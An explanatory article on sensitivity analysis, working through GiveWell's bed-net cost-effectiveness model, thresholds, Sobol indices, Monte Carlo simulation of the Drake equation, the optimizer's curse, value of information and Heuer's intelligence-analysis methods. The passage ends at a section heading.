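# Sensitivity analysis: finding which assumptions drive a conclusion

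## Changing one or two inputs at a time

Sensitivity analysis studies how much a conclusion would change if its assumptions were different. Engineers, economists and health agencies use it on mathematical models, usually to learn which few assumptions most affect the result and how wrong those would have to be to change a decision. The same question applies to arguments in plain words, though the techniques are looser.

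A model here is any rule that turns inputs into a result, such as a spreadsheet, a set of equations or a rough hand calculation. An input is a number or assumption that the model uses (many fields call it a parameter). The analyst chooses a best guess for each input, and the result of using all the best guesses is the base case. The analyst also gives each input a range, from a low value to a high value that they still find plausible. In one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst moves one input across its range while keeping the others at their best guesses, records the results, and then repeats this for the next input.

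Decision analysis became a discipline in the 1960s, with Ronald Howard at Stanford among its founders, and it used one-way analysis for screening. Getting full probability distributions from experts is slow, so analysts first varied the inputs one at a time, then sought distributions only for those that changed the result. A tornado diagram shows the results of this screening. It has one horizontal bar per input, running from the lowest result to the highest, with the widest bar on top, so the stack narrows downwards like a funnel cloud. Engineering economists used an alternative, the spiderplot, which draws a line for each input to show the result at every size of change. Ted Eschenbach's *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* (1992) recommended using both, because a tornado diagram can summarise many inputs, while a spiderplot gives more detail about a few, including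 how much change brings the result to break-even.

One-way analysis is still routine. In *Tornado Diagrams Only Tell Us 5% of the Story*, Taylor and Davis (2024) reviewed recent appraisals by NICE, the British body that judges whether medical treatments are worth their cost. They found one-way analysis in every appraisal and a tornado diagram in the vast majority.

### A bed-net campaign in Uganda

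GiveWell, an American nonprofit that researches charities and directs donors' money to them, publishes its models in enough detail to work an example by hand. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) sets out a simplified model of a GiveWell grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for insecticide-treated bed nets in Uganda. In the base case, a dollar spent on the nets does 18 times as much good as a dollar handed directly to poor households, written as 18x.

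For each main input the model has a best guess and a 25th and 75th percentile. GiveWell thinks there is one chance in four that the true value lies below the lower figure and one in four that it lies above the upper one. The inputs combine roughly like this:

result ∝ (malaria death rate × effect of nets × years of coverage ÷ cost per child) × (1 + older people's deaths + later income) × (1 + other benefits) × (1 + charity adjustment) × (1 + funging)

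"Funging" is GiveWell's word for other funders withdrawing money because GiveWell has put some in. GiveWell's best guess is that this removes a third of the good (−33%). The terms for older people and for later income (children who escape malaria may earn more as adults) are percentages of the benefit from preventing deaths of children under five, so they add to that benefit before the remaining adjustments multiply the total.

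One-way analysis is easy when a model multiplies its inputs, because only ratios matter. Halving the death rate halves the result. Ratios are also safer here because the simplified table is internally inconsistent. At $22 a child, a million dollars reaches about 45,000 children, but the table lists 65,838. The structure is still consistent with the finished version of the model in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023). In that version, the benefit from preventing child deaths is worth 10x on its own and makes up 59% of all benefits. Dividing 10 by 0.59 and applying the later adjustments gives a little over 15x, close to GiveWell's 15.5x.

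Here are the one-way results for the 18x model, in tornado order.

| Input | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Result | Width of bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly malaria death rate, under five | 0.6% | 0.3% to 0.9% | 9x to 27x | 18 |
| Funging | −33% | −58% to −14% | 11.3x to 23.1x | 11.8 |
| Cost per child under five reached | $22 | $18 to $30 | 13.2x to 22x | 8.8 |
| Years of effective coverage | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 13.5x to 20.7x | 7.2 |
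| Later income gains | 71% | 37% to 102% | 14.7x to 21x | 6.3 |
| Effect of nets on malaria deaths | 51% | 45% to 58% | 15.9x to 20.5x | 4.6 |
| Other benefits and downsides | 38% | 26% to 51% | 16.4x to 19.7x | 3.3 |
| Charity-level adjustment | −4% | −10% to 0% | 16.9x to 18.8x | 1.9 |
| Deaths averted at five and older | 15% | 10% to 25% | 17.5x to 19x | 1.5 |

In GiveWell's own one-way figures for the finished model, which estimates 15.5x, the same five inputs rank highest, in the same order. Varying the death rate alone moves the estimate between 8x and 21x, and varying funging alone moves it between 10x and 20x.

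The effect of nets on malaria deaths ranks only sixth in its influence on the result, even though it has been tested in randomised trials and is the input most people would think of first when asked whether bed nets work. The result depends far more on how many children malaria kills in Uganda, where records of causes of death are unreliable, and on what other donors would have done, which nobody can observe.

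### Thresholds

A wide bar matters to a decision only if it reaches the point where the decision changes. The input's value at that point is its threshold value. GiveWell funds programmes whose estimated result meets a minimum, which depends on how much money GiveWell expects to have. In 2024 the minimum was 10x for grants outside its short list of top charities, according to GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025* (2025).

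The Uganda result meets a 10x bar until it falls to 10/18, or about 56%, of its base case. Lowering the death rate from 0.6% to about 0.33% would bring it to that point, and 0.33% is within GiveWell's range. No other input would do this within its own range. Funging would have to reach −63%, coverage would have to drop to 1.1 years, or the cost per child would have to rise to about $40. Removing the income gains entirely would still leave about 11x. GiveWell says it is nervous about how much of the benefit comes from income, given how speculative the evidence is, but at a 10x bar this concern doesn't change the conclusion by itself.

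GiveWell expects more money, so in 2026 it lowered its funding threshold from 8x to 6x, the figure it gave for May. (In November 2025 it also changed how it calculates the cash benchmark, but it regards the old and new multiples as comparable.) With 6x in the same model, the death rate could fall to 0.2%, well outside the range, before the grant failed. The tornado chart is the same as before, but the death rate, its top bar, can no longer change the decision within that range.

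A practical advantage of a threshold over a bar is that you don't have to choose a range for the input. Two people who disagree about how uncertain the death rate is can still agree to focus on whether the rate is above or below 0.33%.

### Two inputs together

One-way analysis has an obvious blind spot. Funging at its 25th percentile leaves the result at 11.3x, and coverage at its 25th percentile leaves it at 13.5x. Each looks safe against a 10x bar. Two-way sensitivity analysis changes both at once:

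| | Funging −58% | Funging −33% | Funging −14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years of coverage | 8.5x | 13.5x | 17.3x |
| 2.0 years | 11.3x | 18x | 23.1x |
| 2.3 years | 13.0x | 20.7x | 26.6x |

With both inputs low, the grant fails. The threshold is now a line through the grid instead of a single number. With 2.0 years of coverage, funging can get as bad as −63% before the grant fails, but with 1.5 years the limit is about −50%. The result with both inputs low is 8.5x, not the 6.8x you would get by adding the separate losses in the tornado chart (6.7 points for low funging and 4.5 for low coverage). The inputs are multiplied, so the second loss applies only to what remains after the first.

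A death rate of 0.3% and funging of −58% together also take the result below today's 6x bar, to 5.6x, although neither alone takes it below 9x.

A corner where both inputs are bad is more worrying if they often go wrong together. If they are independent, the chance that both fall in their worst quarter is one in sixteen. If whatever makes one bad tends to make the other bad as well, the chance could approach one in four. In other pairs, a bad value of one input may tend to come with a good value of the other. For example, other funders plausibly concentrate on places where malaria kills most, so a high death rate would come with heavier funging and the two effects would partly cancel. Neither a tornado diagram nor a two-way grid shows how the inputs are related, so the analyst has to get that information elsewhere.

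Nine inputs also make 36 pairs, which is too many grids to read, and 84 triples. Setting all nine inputs to their unfavourable percentiles gives a Uganda result of about 1.9x, but this worst case is too unlikely to help much. If the inputs are independent, the chance of all nine being at least that bad is one in 262,144. GiveWell's own range for the overall result, 7x to 27x, comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws all the inputs at random many times.

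### What the bars depend on

The length of a bar is how strongly the model responds to an input multiplied by how wide a range someone chose for it. In a model that mostly multiplies its inputs, the same percentage change in any main input has nearly the same effect (a 10% rise in the death rate changes the result as much as a 10% rise in coverage), so the order of the bars largely reflects the widths of the ranges.

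The charity-level adjustment shows that a bar's length depends on the range chosen for the input. In the simplified table, the adjustment ranges from −10% to 0%, and its bar is the second shortest. In the finished model, the best guess is still −4%, but the range is −20% to −2%. Using this wider range in the 18x model lengthens the bar from 1.9 to 3.4, making it longer than the bar for other benefits, even though the charity and the arithmetic are unchanged.

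The ranges in the finished model came from GiveWell staff. Three who knew the research each gave an interval that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true value, and a fourth reviewed their intervals and chose the final one by judgement. GiveWell did this only for Uganda and used a formula to apply the widths to other countries, so the tornado charts for those countries depend partly on four people's judgements about Uganda.

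GiveWell gives two reasons for relying on judgement. Most of these inputs have no statistical margin of error; for example, there is no sample from which to compute one for what another donor would have done. Where a margin exists, it leaves out doubts about how the study was run or whether its effect would carry over. The British appraisals mostly took their ranges from standard errors or confidence intervals. Taylor and Davis object that a bar drawn to the ends of a 95% interval shows the decision maker only the outcomes at the edges, each with a 2.5% chance of being exceeded, and nothing in between. They suggest marking deciles, quartiles and threshold points along the bar. GiveWell's percentiles already do part of this, but half of the probability lies outside the bar, so a reader would be wrong to take 9x as the worst result that the death rate could produce.

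The choice of rows also matters, because several of the nine inputs combine more than one assumption. The death rate, in the top row, is an example. The finished model assumes that for every death recorded as malaria, another 0.75 deaths recorded under other causes are also due to malaria. GiveWell calls that figure a highly uncertain best guess. Although it has no row of its own, setting it to zero lowers the death rate by 43% and the result from 15.5x to about 9x, which could rule out the grant if the bar is 10x.

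Bundling inputs also hid a mistake elsewhere. The 51% effect of nets already includes a deduction for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, which GiveWell estimated for each country by averaging laboratory tests. In many countries, those tests ranged from 0% to 100% of mosquitoes killed. The averages produced a 59% deduction in Chad and 14% in neighboring Nigeria, and GiveWell concluded that it had mostly been measuring noise. A comparison between countries exposed the mistake, because the gap looked implausible and this input was driving it. A one-way analysis of Uganda alone would not have caught it.

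Finally, each bar is calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct. In the simplified model, income gains are a percentage of the child-mortality benefit, so halving the death rate halves the income gains too. But the later earnings at stake are those of children who survive malaria. If GiveWell has overestimated how often malaria kills but is right about how many children fall ill, the income gains should not change, and a death rate of 0.3% gives about 12x instead of 9x. The death rate was the only input that could bring the result below 10x on its own, and it no longer does. Tying income gains to deaths is a structural assumption, meaning one about how inputs combine, and varying the inputs can't test it.

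### The method in use

Before 2023, GiveWell ran optimistic and pessimistic scenarios case by case and seldom published them. It now runs and publishes them routinely. A macro in its bed-net spreadsheet sets chosen inputs to their 25th or 75th percentile and records the result, and grant pages show these results in a column next to the best guesses. *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking*, by staff at Good Ventures, describes a less formal version, in which they make several copies of a rough estimate with optimistic and pessimistic inputs.

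The rankings differ from place to place. The net campaign in Ondo, Nigeria, had a base case of 16x. Varying the death rate again moved the result most, from 8x to 25x, and years of coverage ranked second. Funging moved the result only from 15x to 18x, because neither of the two big malaria funders covers that state. The rankings also seem to match where research effort goes. Before the $276 million grant described in *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), GiveWell did further research on three inputs in particular: how well nets prevent malaria, how many children the disease kills in specific areas, and how long the nets last. Those inputs have three of the four widest bars in the Ondo table.

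An open-source web tool from 2026, made outside GiveWell, reproduces GiveWell's models of five charities and adds a simplified approximation for a sixth, GiveDirectly, which hands out cash. Anyone can change an input and see how the ranking responds. One experiment changed the moral weights, the numbers GiveWell uses to compare averting a death with raising an income. Doubling the weight on deaths under five doubled the results of all four charities that mainly prevent child deaths, so their order relative to each other didn't change. Changing costs affected the order more. Doubling the cost per child in the Democratic Republic of Congo cut the bed-net programme there from 14.6x to 7.3x, putting it behind several programmes it had led.

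The finding about moral weights is narrower than it looks, though. Deworming, whose benefits come through income, stood at 35x in its best country and nets at 23x in theirs, so doubling the figure for nets puts them ahead. But the exact doubling comes from the same structural shortcut as before, which ties income benefits to deaths. On GiveWell's Uganda proportions, where child deaths are 59% of the benefit, the figure for nets would rise by 59%, to about 37x, roughly level with deworming.

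The tests above use only the model itself, but its estimates can also be compared with later results. GiveWell staff did this in *Looking Back to Give Better*, a webinar held in June 2026. The clearest example was a $17 million grant made in 2020 to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums for bringing infants to be vaccinated. GiveWell had expected the grant to avert about 4,000 deaths and now estimates about 8,000, mainly because the cost per child enrolled was about half the roughly $40 it had predicted. Economies of scale, savings by the charity and a fall in the Nigerian currency lowered the cost. Alex Cohen, a program director, recalled that the original estimate had been close to the funding bar.

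Would a tornado have found it? Cost would certainly have had a bar. But if GiveWell had given it the same proportional range as in the Uganda table, the bar would have run from about $33 to $55, and $20 is a long way outside that. Disease burden, the input that tops the net models, barely mattered here. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), an earlier account of the same grants, had also updated its mortality data and found no major effect overall. (GiveWell found a calculation error in that version soon after publishing it, but the conclusion that the grants did much better than expected has survived.)

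Of the other cases, a 2023 net campaign in DRC performed about as expected, but a programme of chlorine dispensers at water points did much worse. The dispensers were installed as planned, but only about a third as many people used them as GiveWell had estimated. The estimate relied on the charity's own monitoring, whose protocol GiveWell had checked and thought it understood. GiveWell now believes most of the gap arose because field staff departed from that protocol, for instance in which households they visited and how they read the chlorine tests. Julie Faller, another program director, counted three or four such biases, which multiplied into a large error.

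## Changing all inputs together, and deciding what to find out

One-way analysis is bad at showing the effect of errors that multiply, as those in the chlorine estimate did, and in an extreme case it shows nothing. Take the model Y = X₁ × X₂, where the inputs are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) In the base case both inputs are 0. However far you move one input, Y stays at 0 because the other is still 0, so both bars in the tornado diagram have zero width. But Y has a variance of 1, as large as that of either input, and all of it comes from both inputs varying at once.

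Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of a result among the inputs. The first-order index measures what an input does by itself:

S₁ = V(E[Y | X₁]) ÷ V(Y)

Fix X₁ at some value, average the result over everything else, and see how much that average varies as X₁ changes. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains the index as the share of the variance you would expect to remove by fixing X₁. The total index also counts interactions:

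T₁ = E[V(Y | all inputs except X₁)] ÷ V(Y)

This time you fix everything except X₁ and ask how much variance remains on average. In the example, the average of Y for any given X₁ is X₁ × 0 = 0, so S₁ = 0. For a given X₂, the variance of Y is X₂², which averages 1, so T₁ = 1. X₂ has the same indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) reports the same pattern for a model of this kind. The two totals add up to 2 because each includes the whole interaction. It is therefore reasonable to ignore an input if its total index is near zero, but not just because its first-order index is zero.

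Few real models are this extreme. Suppose the death rate and funging in the Uganda model each have a 25% chance of being at their 25th percentile, a 50% chance at their best guess and a 25% chance at their 75th percentile, while the other seven inputs stay fixed. The first-order indices are then about 0.66 for the death rate and 0.30 for funging, which leaves only 0.04 for the interaction.

Another argument against moving one input at a time is geometric. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) offered it as "possibly definitive" in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If every input is scaled so that its range has length 1, the possible combinations fill a cube with one dimension per input. One-way runs start at the centre and move straight towards the faces, so they stay within the sphere that just touches those faces. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half the cube. With nine,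 as in the Uganda model, it fills about 0.6%. With ten it fills 0.25%, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) point out in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*.

This argument is only about volume, though, and an unexplored corner matters only if the model does something unexpected there. If a model simply adds up its inputs, the one-way results already determine the output at every corner, and Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for linear models. They also give reasons why modellers still change one input at a time. If only one input moved, it must have caused the change in the output. Moving many inputs together is more likely to crash the model. Reporting the full range of results can also be unwelcome, for example when a client learns that a project might produce either large gains or large losses.

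Computing Sobol indices can take thousands of model runs, so analysts of slow models often start with Morris screening, which Max Morris published in 1991. They change one input at a time, repeat this from many random starting points, and record the average size of each input's effect and how much it varies between starting points. They can then discard the inputs that hardly matter, but the results don't measure exactly how much the others matter.

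### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation needs more from the analyst than a low and a high value for each input. The steps are:

1. Choose a probability distribution for every uncertain input.
2. Draw one value for each input at random. If some inputs tend to rise and fall together, draw them together.
3. Run the model on those values and record the result.
4. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.
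5. Read off the mean and percentiles of the recorded results, and how often each option came out best.

Saltelli and colleagues use "uncertainty analysis" for measuring the resulting spread and "sensitivity analysis" for the next step, working out which inputs the spread comes from. Economists often call both steps "sensitivity analysis".

Health economists routinely use Monte Carlo simulation, which they call probabilistic sensitivity analysis. Each run gives a cost and a health gain for each treatment, and the analyst plots the runs as a cloud of points. A second chart shows how often a treatment is the best buy at each price a health service might pay for a unit of health. Froolow, who builds such models for a pharmaceutical company and wrote an essay on GiveWell's models in 2022, describes correlation between inputs as basically a solved problem in the field. The analyst estimates how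 the inputs vary together and draws from that joint distribution. But for many of GiveWell's inputs, someone would first have to guess the correlations.

### A high average and an empty galaxy

Simulation can overturn a conclusion that looked certain when every input was a best guess. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars that they seem inevitable. The usual model, the Drake equation, estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, by multiplying seven factors. They are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology arises, and the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts.

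*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) begins with a toy model. It multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilisation arising at a star, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the midpoint, 0.1, gives one chance in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means an expected 100 civilisations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of none. But when the nine factors were drawn at random, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

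The simulation still averages 100 civilisations per galaxy, because the mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means. That average combines some very crowded galaxies with many that are nearly empty. The expected number is below about nine in half of the draws, and below one in a good many.

Sandberg and colleagues used two sets of distributions for the full equation. They produced the first by drawing each factor at random from earlier published estimates, and based the second on their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty.

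| | Published estimates, recombined | Their own distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

Most of the second column comes from one input, the fraction of habitable planets on which life starts. With every other factor fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of being alone in the galaxy is still 41%. Making life's typical rate of origin ten billion times higher changes little, because the distribution for that rate is so wide. Its standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, so the chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in ten billion is about 42%. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, that chance would be about 2%.

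A critic would therefore need to attack the width. Sandberg and colleagues defend it on chemical grounds. The volume of material in which life could have started is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, and the rate of the necessary reactions may fall exponentially with the size of the molecules involved. They regard their width as conservative. The recombined published estimates give some independent support, since they don't rely on this width and still make an empty galaxy quite likely, although with lower probabilities.

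The input that matters most can change with the question, even when the subject is the same. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, also ran Monte Carlo simulations, but to study direct contact, and concluded that the lifetime of civilisations matters most because it limits how far each one can spread. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, also simulated contact. Even with plenty of habitable planets, the median probability of contact stayed below 0.42 across a wide range of parameters. It was below 0.06 if life usually needs about 4.5 billion years to reach space, as it did on Earth.

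### Which inputs decide GiveWell's ranking

Two outsiders have run GiveWell's charity models while varying all the inputs together. The first rebuilt the 2019 models of eight charities in Python and gave every input a 90% interval extending 20% either side of GiveWell's best guess. The average results hardly changed (the figure for bed nets fell by about 4%), so relying on best guesses hadn't caused a large error of the kind in the toy galaxy, at least with ranges this narrow.

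This analyst also asked which inputs would most change the order of the charities. These were inputs that affect only one or a few charities, such as the cost per person of particular deworming programmes. Changing an input that all the charities share tends to raise or lower them together, which leaves their order the same. The analyst used equal ranges to keep personal opinion out, and warned that the results therefore reflect how the models are built more than they reflect the world. GiveWell knows the cost of a net far better than it knows how deworming affects a child's income decades later, and varying both by 20% ignores that difference.

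Froolow instead set each range by how well the number seemed to be known, using 5%, 20% or 50% either side of GiveWell's figure for most inputs. In the base case of this 2022 model, Sightsavers' deworming programme ranked first. Froolow's tornado diagram included only the changes that would put another charity first. Its main inputs were moral or philosophical: the discount rate (how much less a future benefit counts than a present one), the value of extra income compared with a year of life, and the formula that converts income into wellbeing. Facts such as how well nets prevent malaria had less influence.

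This is consistent with the web-tool experiment, in which doubling the weight on children's deaths left four life-saving charities in the same order. Froolow compared deworming, which mainly raises later incomes, with vitamin A supplements and bed nets, which mainly save lives. Changing the value of income relative to life therefore changes how the two groups compare. Froolow also looked only at which charity ranked first, and the top charities were close together.

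Froolow repeatedly warns that the analyst's choice of ranges partly determines the answer. For example, in the simulation Froolow varied GiveWell's 4% discount rate from 0% to 6%, because 8% seemed absurd. This lopsided range probably explains why nets and vitamin A did better on average than Sightsavers, the reverse of the base case.

The simulation ran 500 times. Sightsavers ranked first in about a third of the runs and Helen Keller International's vitamin A programme in another third. Malaria Consortium ranked first in only about 5%, despite a good average, because whenever malaria was worse than expected, the Against Malaria Foundation gained too and usually stayed just ahead. How often a charity ranks first is therefore a poor guide to how to divide a donation. It doesn't measure how far ahead or behind the charity is, and it is low for a good charity whose results rise and fall with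 those of a slightly better one.

### Should a doubtful estimate count for less?

GiveWell ranks programmes by its best guesses. Noah Haber argued in *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (2022) that this biases GiveWell towards programmes with weak evidence. The essay shared first place in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work.

The mechanism is the optimizer's curse, which Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Suppose that many programmes are really worth 8x and the funding bar is 10x. If the estimates have a standard error of 1x, about 2% of them will pass by luck. If the standard error is 4x, 31% will. Although each estimate is unbiased, the programmes that pass have all been overestimated, and most of them come from the noisier group.

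Haber proposed putting distributions on the inputs, running a Monte Carlo simulation and judging each programme by a low percentile of the result, such as the 20th. A programme with a wide spread of results would then need a higher average to pass.

GiveWell replied that it already corrects for doubt by adjusting its inputs. One trial found that deworming children raised their adult income by 10%, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect because nobody has replicated the result and it seems too large. Judging the programme by a low percentile as well would penalise it twice for the same doubt. GiveWell prefers adjusting inputs to adjusting final results because its staff have some idea how much deworming could plausibly raise income, but much less idea what multiple of cash a deworming programme should achieve.

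The textbook solution is closer to GiveWell's approach than to Haber's percentile. It combines each estimate with a prior, meaning what you would have expected before seeing the evidence, and gives noisy evidence less weight. Suppose the prior is 8x with a standard deviation of 2x, and the new estimate is 14x. With normal distributions and a standard error of 1x, the combined figure is 12.8x. With a standard error of 4x, it is 9.2x, which misses a 10x bar. A fixed percentile also penalises noise, but it doesn't give a best estimate of the value. The Uganda nets would fail a 10x bar under the percentile rule, since even the 25th percentile of their result is 7x.

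The real disagreement is over whether GiveWell's inputs have been corrected enough, and GiveWell admits that some weren't. Besides the insecticide tests, it found that in its data, rotavirus accounted for 2% of children's diarrhoea deaths in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. If the 2% figure were right, the rotavirus vaccine would be almost useless in Bihar, but a trial in India had found that it cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%. GiveWell also concedes that it can't prove its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, because it seldom observes the true values.

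The harm the curse does depends on how much the programmes really differ. A reader of Haber's essay objected that its demonstrations drew the true values from a normal distribution, which puts the best programmes close together. In the reader's example, the programmes at the 95th and 99th percentiles were 1 unit apart under a normal distribution and 10 apart under a fairly cautious skewed one, and errors are much less likely to reverse a gap of 10. Haber answered that the proposed simulation doesn't assume normality. A comment under *How we plan to approach uncertainty*, a forum copy of GiveWell's reply, said more generally that the curse does little harm if only the ranking matters and the true values have a thicker tail than the errors.

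There is some evidence that the ranking can change. In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Tanae Rao combined simulated results for GiveWell's top charities with a sceptical prior, and New Incentives, the vaccination charity, fell from second place to fourth. It stayed second when Rao included only an eighth of the estimated spread, so a simulation that omits some of the uncertainty could rank charities differently from a complete one. Rao called the calculation rough and no longer endorses every argument in the post.

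GiveWell has kept its rule. In *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty*, Alex Cohen answered a question that used figures up to June 2024. Cohen said GiveWell had not yet added the ranges it had promised for its overall results and still should, but would not base decisions on them.

### What is worth finding out

For someone deciding what to research, variance has the same weakness as the length of a bar: it ignores whether the decision would change. Value of information measures the improvement in the decision. For an input X:

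value of information = E[max E(value | X)] − max E(value)

Each "max" means choosing the best available option. In the first term, you choose after learning X, and you average over X's possible values. In the second, you choose now, without learning X.

Suppose a donor can fund either the Uganda nets or an alternative that is certainly worth 10x. The 25%, 50% and 25% chances from before still apply, and every other input stays at its best guess.

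| Death rate | Chance | Nets | Best choice | Value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 25% | 9x | Alternative | 10x |
| 0.6% | 50% | 18x | Nets | 18x |
| 0.9% | 25% | 27x | Nets | 27x |

A donor who knows the death rate gets 18.25x on average, while one who doesn't will fund the nets and get 18x. The information is therefore worth 0.25x, so for a $1 million grant it does as much good as $25,000 spent on the alternative. A study of the death rate would be worth at most that much, since real studies leave some doubt.

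Funging has the second-longest bar in the tornado diagram and accounts for 30% of the variance in the two-input calculation. But learning it alone is worth nothing, because the donor would fund the nets whether they come out at 11.3x, 18x or 23.1x, all of which are above 10x.

Learning about funging can still help when combined with learning the death rate. If both inputs are uncertain and independent, learning the death rate alone is worth 0.30x, learning funging alone is still worth nothing, and learning both is worth 0.40x. Once the donor knows that the death rate is 0.3%, the nets could be worth anything from 5.6x to 11.6x depending on funging, so funging then affects the choice. It therefore makes sense to study the death rate first and look into funging only if the death rate turns out to be low.

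The value of learning an input also depends on the alternative. Learning the death rate alone would be worth nothing if the alternative were worth 6x, but 2.25x if it were worth 18x. Awotwe, Paulden and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis*, found a similar shift when they compared two genomic tests for early breast cancer and ranked the inputs by their value of information. If the health service would pay £20,000 per unit of health, only one input, a probability, contributed to doubt about the decision. At £30,000, the value placed on patients' health and the cost also contributed.

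Sometimes the calculation shows that research can stop. Froolow cites a 2015 analysis by Claxton and colleagues of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. They concluded that doctors could have adopted the drug five years earlier, without several large and expensive trials, because further evidence had already become worth so little.

Froolow also tried the method on GiveWell. In one example, he looked at how much of a donation's value Helen Keller International loses through problems such as treating the same child twice. GiveWell assumed that 66% of the value remained, but if the true figure were above 92%, the charity would overtake Sightsavers. Treating every figure from 32% to 100% as equally likely gave a 12% chance of this, and made settling the question worth about $4 million. When Froolow used less crude distributions, the question was no longer a priority.

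The questions that stayed on the list included whether the causes of child deaths have changed since the vitamin A trials (worth up to about $1 million to settle) and whether the deworming trial would replicate (about $500,000). Froolow left out the discount rate, one of the most influential inputs, because no trial could measure it.

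## Questioning assumptions without agreed numbers

Many arguments have no numerical model behind them. An analyst who judges that a foreign government won't test a nuclear weapon has a set of reasons, but no base case or percentiles.

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, applied sensitivity analysis to arguments like these. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986. In his experience, when analysts were wrong, the cause was usually an unchallenged assumption rather than bad information. Telling analysts to question their assumptions doesn't help much, because they can't question everything. He therefore suggests an informal sensitivity analysis in which, for each major variable or driving force in the argument, analysts ask how much the final judgement would change if it were different. This identifies the linchpin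 assumptions, whose failure would overturn the conclusion.

Heuer also asks what could make each linchpin out of date, and how we would know that this hasn't already happened. The second question matters because an assumption may have been right for years before it failed. He also wants analysts to try to disprove the assumption instead of confirming it. If they can't think of anything that would change their minds, they may be too committed to notice contrary evidence.

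Heuer gives India's 1998 nuclear test as one example. Experts failed to warn of it because they assumed that fear of American economic sanctions would restrain the new Indian government. Heuer's first question would at least have drawn attention to the change of government, since the restraint of earlier governments was weak evidence of what a new one would do.

Heuer also cites Abraham Ben-Zvi, who studied five failures to foresee a surprise attack. Whenever reports of preparations conflicted with a strategic assumption, such as Israel's belief in 1973 that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power, analysts trusted the assumption. Because all five cases were failures, we can't tell from them how often analysts were right to trust an assumption over an alarming report.

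### Experts are poor judges of their own reasons

Heuer describes an unpublished experiment that the psychologist Paul Slovic ran with eight experienced horse-race handicappers. Slovic showed them 88 variables from a typical past-performance chart, such as the weight a horse would carry and its jockey's record. Each handicapper chose the 5 he most wanted to know, then his top 10, 20 and 40. The handicappers then predicted the first five finishers in each of 40 real races four times, with more information each time, and gave their confidence in each prediction.

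On average the extra information didn't improve accuracy. Three handicappers got worse, two got better and three stayed the same, but all eight became steadily more confident. In another experiment, 32 clinical psychologists read a case file in four instalments and answered the same 25 questions after each one. Their confidence also rose strongly, while their accuracy hardly changed.

These two experiments show that a few facts largely determined the judgments. Another tested whether experts know which facts they rely on. Stock market analysts predicted the long-term price rise of 50 securities from figures such as price/earnings ratio and dividend yield, then explained how much weight they had given each figure. The experimenters compared these explanations with a regression, a statistical estimate of how strongly the predictions depended on each figure. Heuer counts at least eight studies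 of this type, and in all of them the regression described the expert's decisions better than the expert did. Experts relied more on a few major factors, and less on minor ones, than they thought.

The regression is in effect a sensitivity analysis of the expert. The informal version Heuer advises relies on analysts to say what their judgement is sensitive to, and these studies found that experts are bad at that. But a regression cannot replace his version in most intelligence work, because it needs dozens of similar cases, and an analyst predicting what one new government will do has only one.

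Heuer's partial solution is to put the reasoning on paper, in a procedure he calls Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses (the possible explanations or outcomes) across the top and the evidence, including any assumptions that influence the judgement, down the side. They then go along each row, marking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them doesn't help to choose between them, just as a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. Next, the analyst goes down the columns, looking for hypotheses to reject.

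Sensitivity analysis is the sixth of Heuer's eight steps. The analyst returns to the few pieces of evidence that decided the result and considers what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading. Someone may also have planted the evidence, so Heuer suggests checking whether the foreign government knew about the source.

In his worked example, he uses invented evidence to judge whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He sets aside Saddam Hussein's public statement because Saddam might say one thing and do another. More frequent or longer radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents point towards retaliation. But the strongest argument against the hypothesis that Iraq will not retaliate is the assumption that doing nothing would mean an unacceptable loss of face for Saddam. Re-examining that assumption therefore makes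 more sense than collecting more reports about broadcasts.

### Linchpins and the Washington sniper

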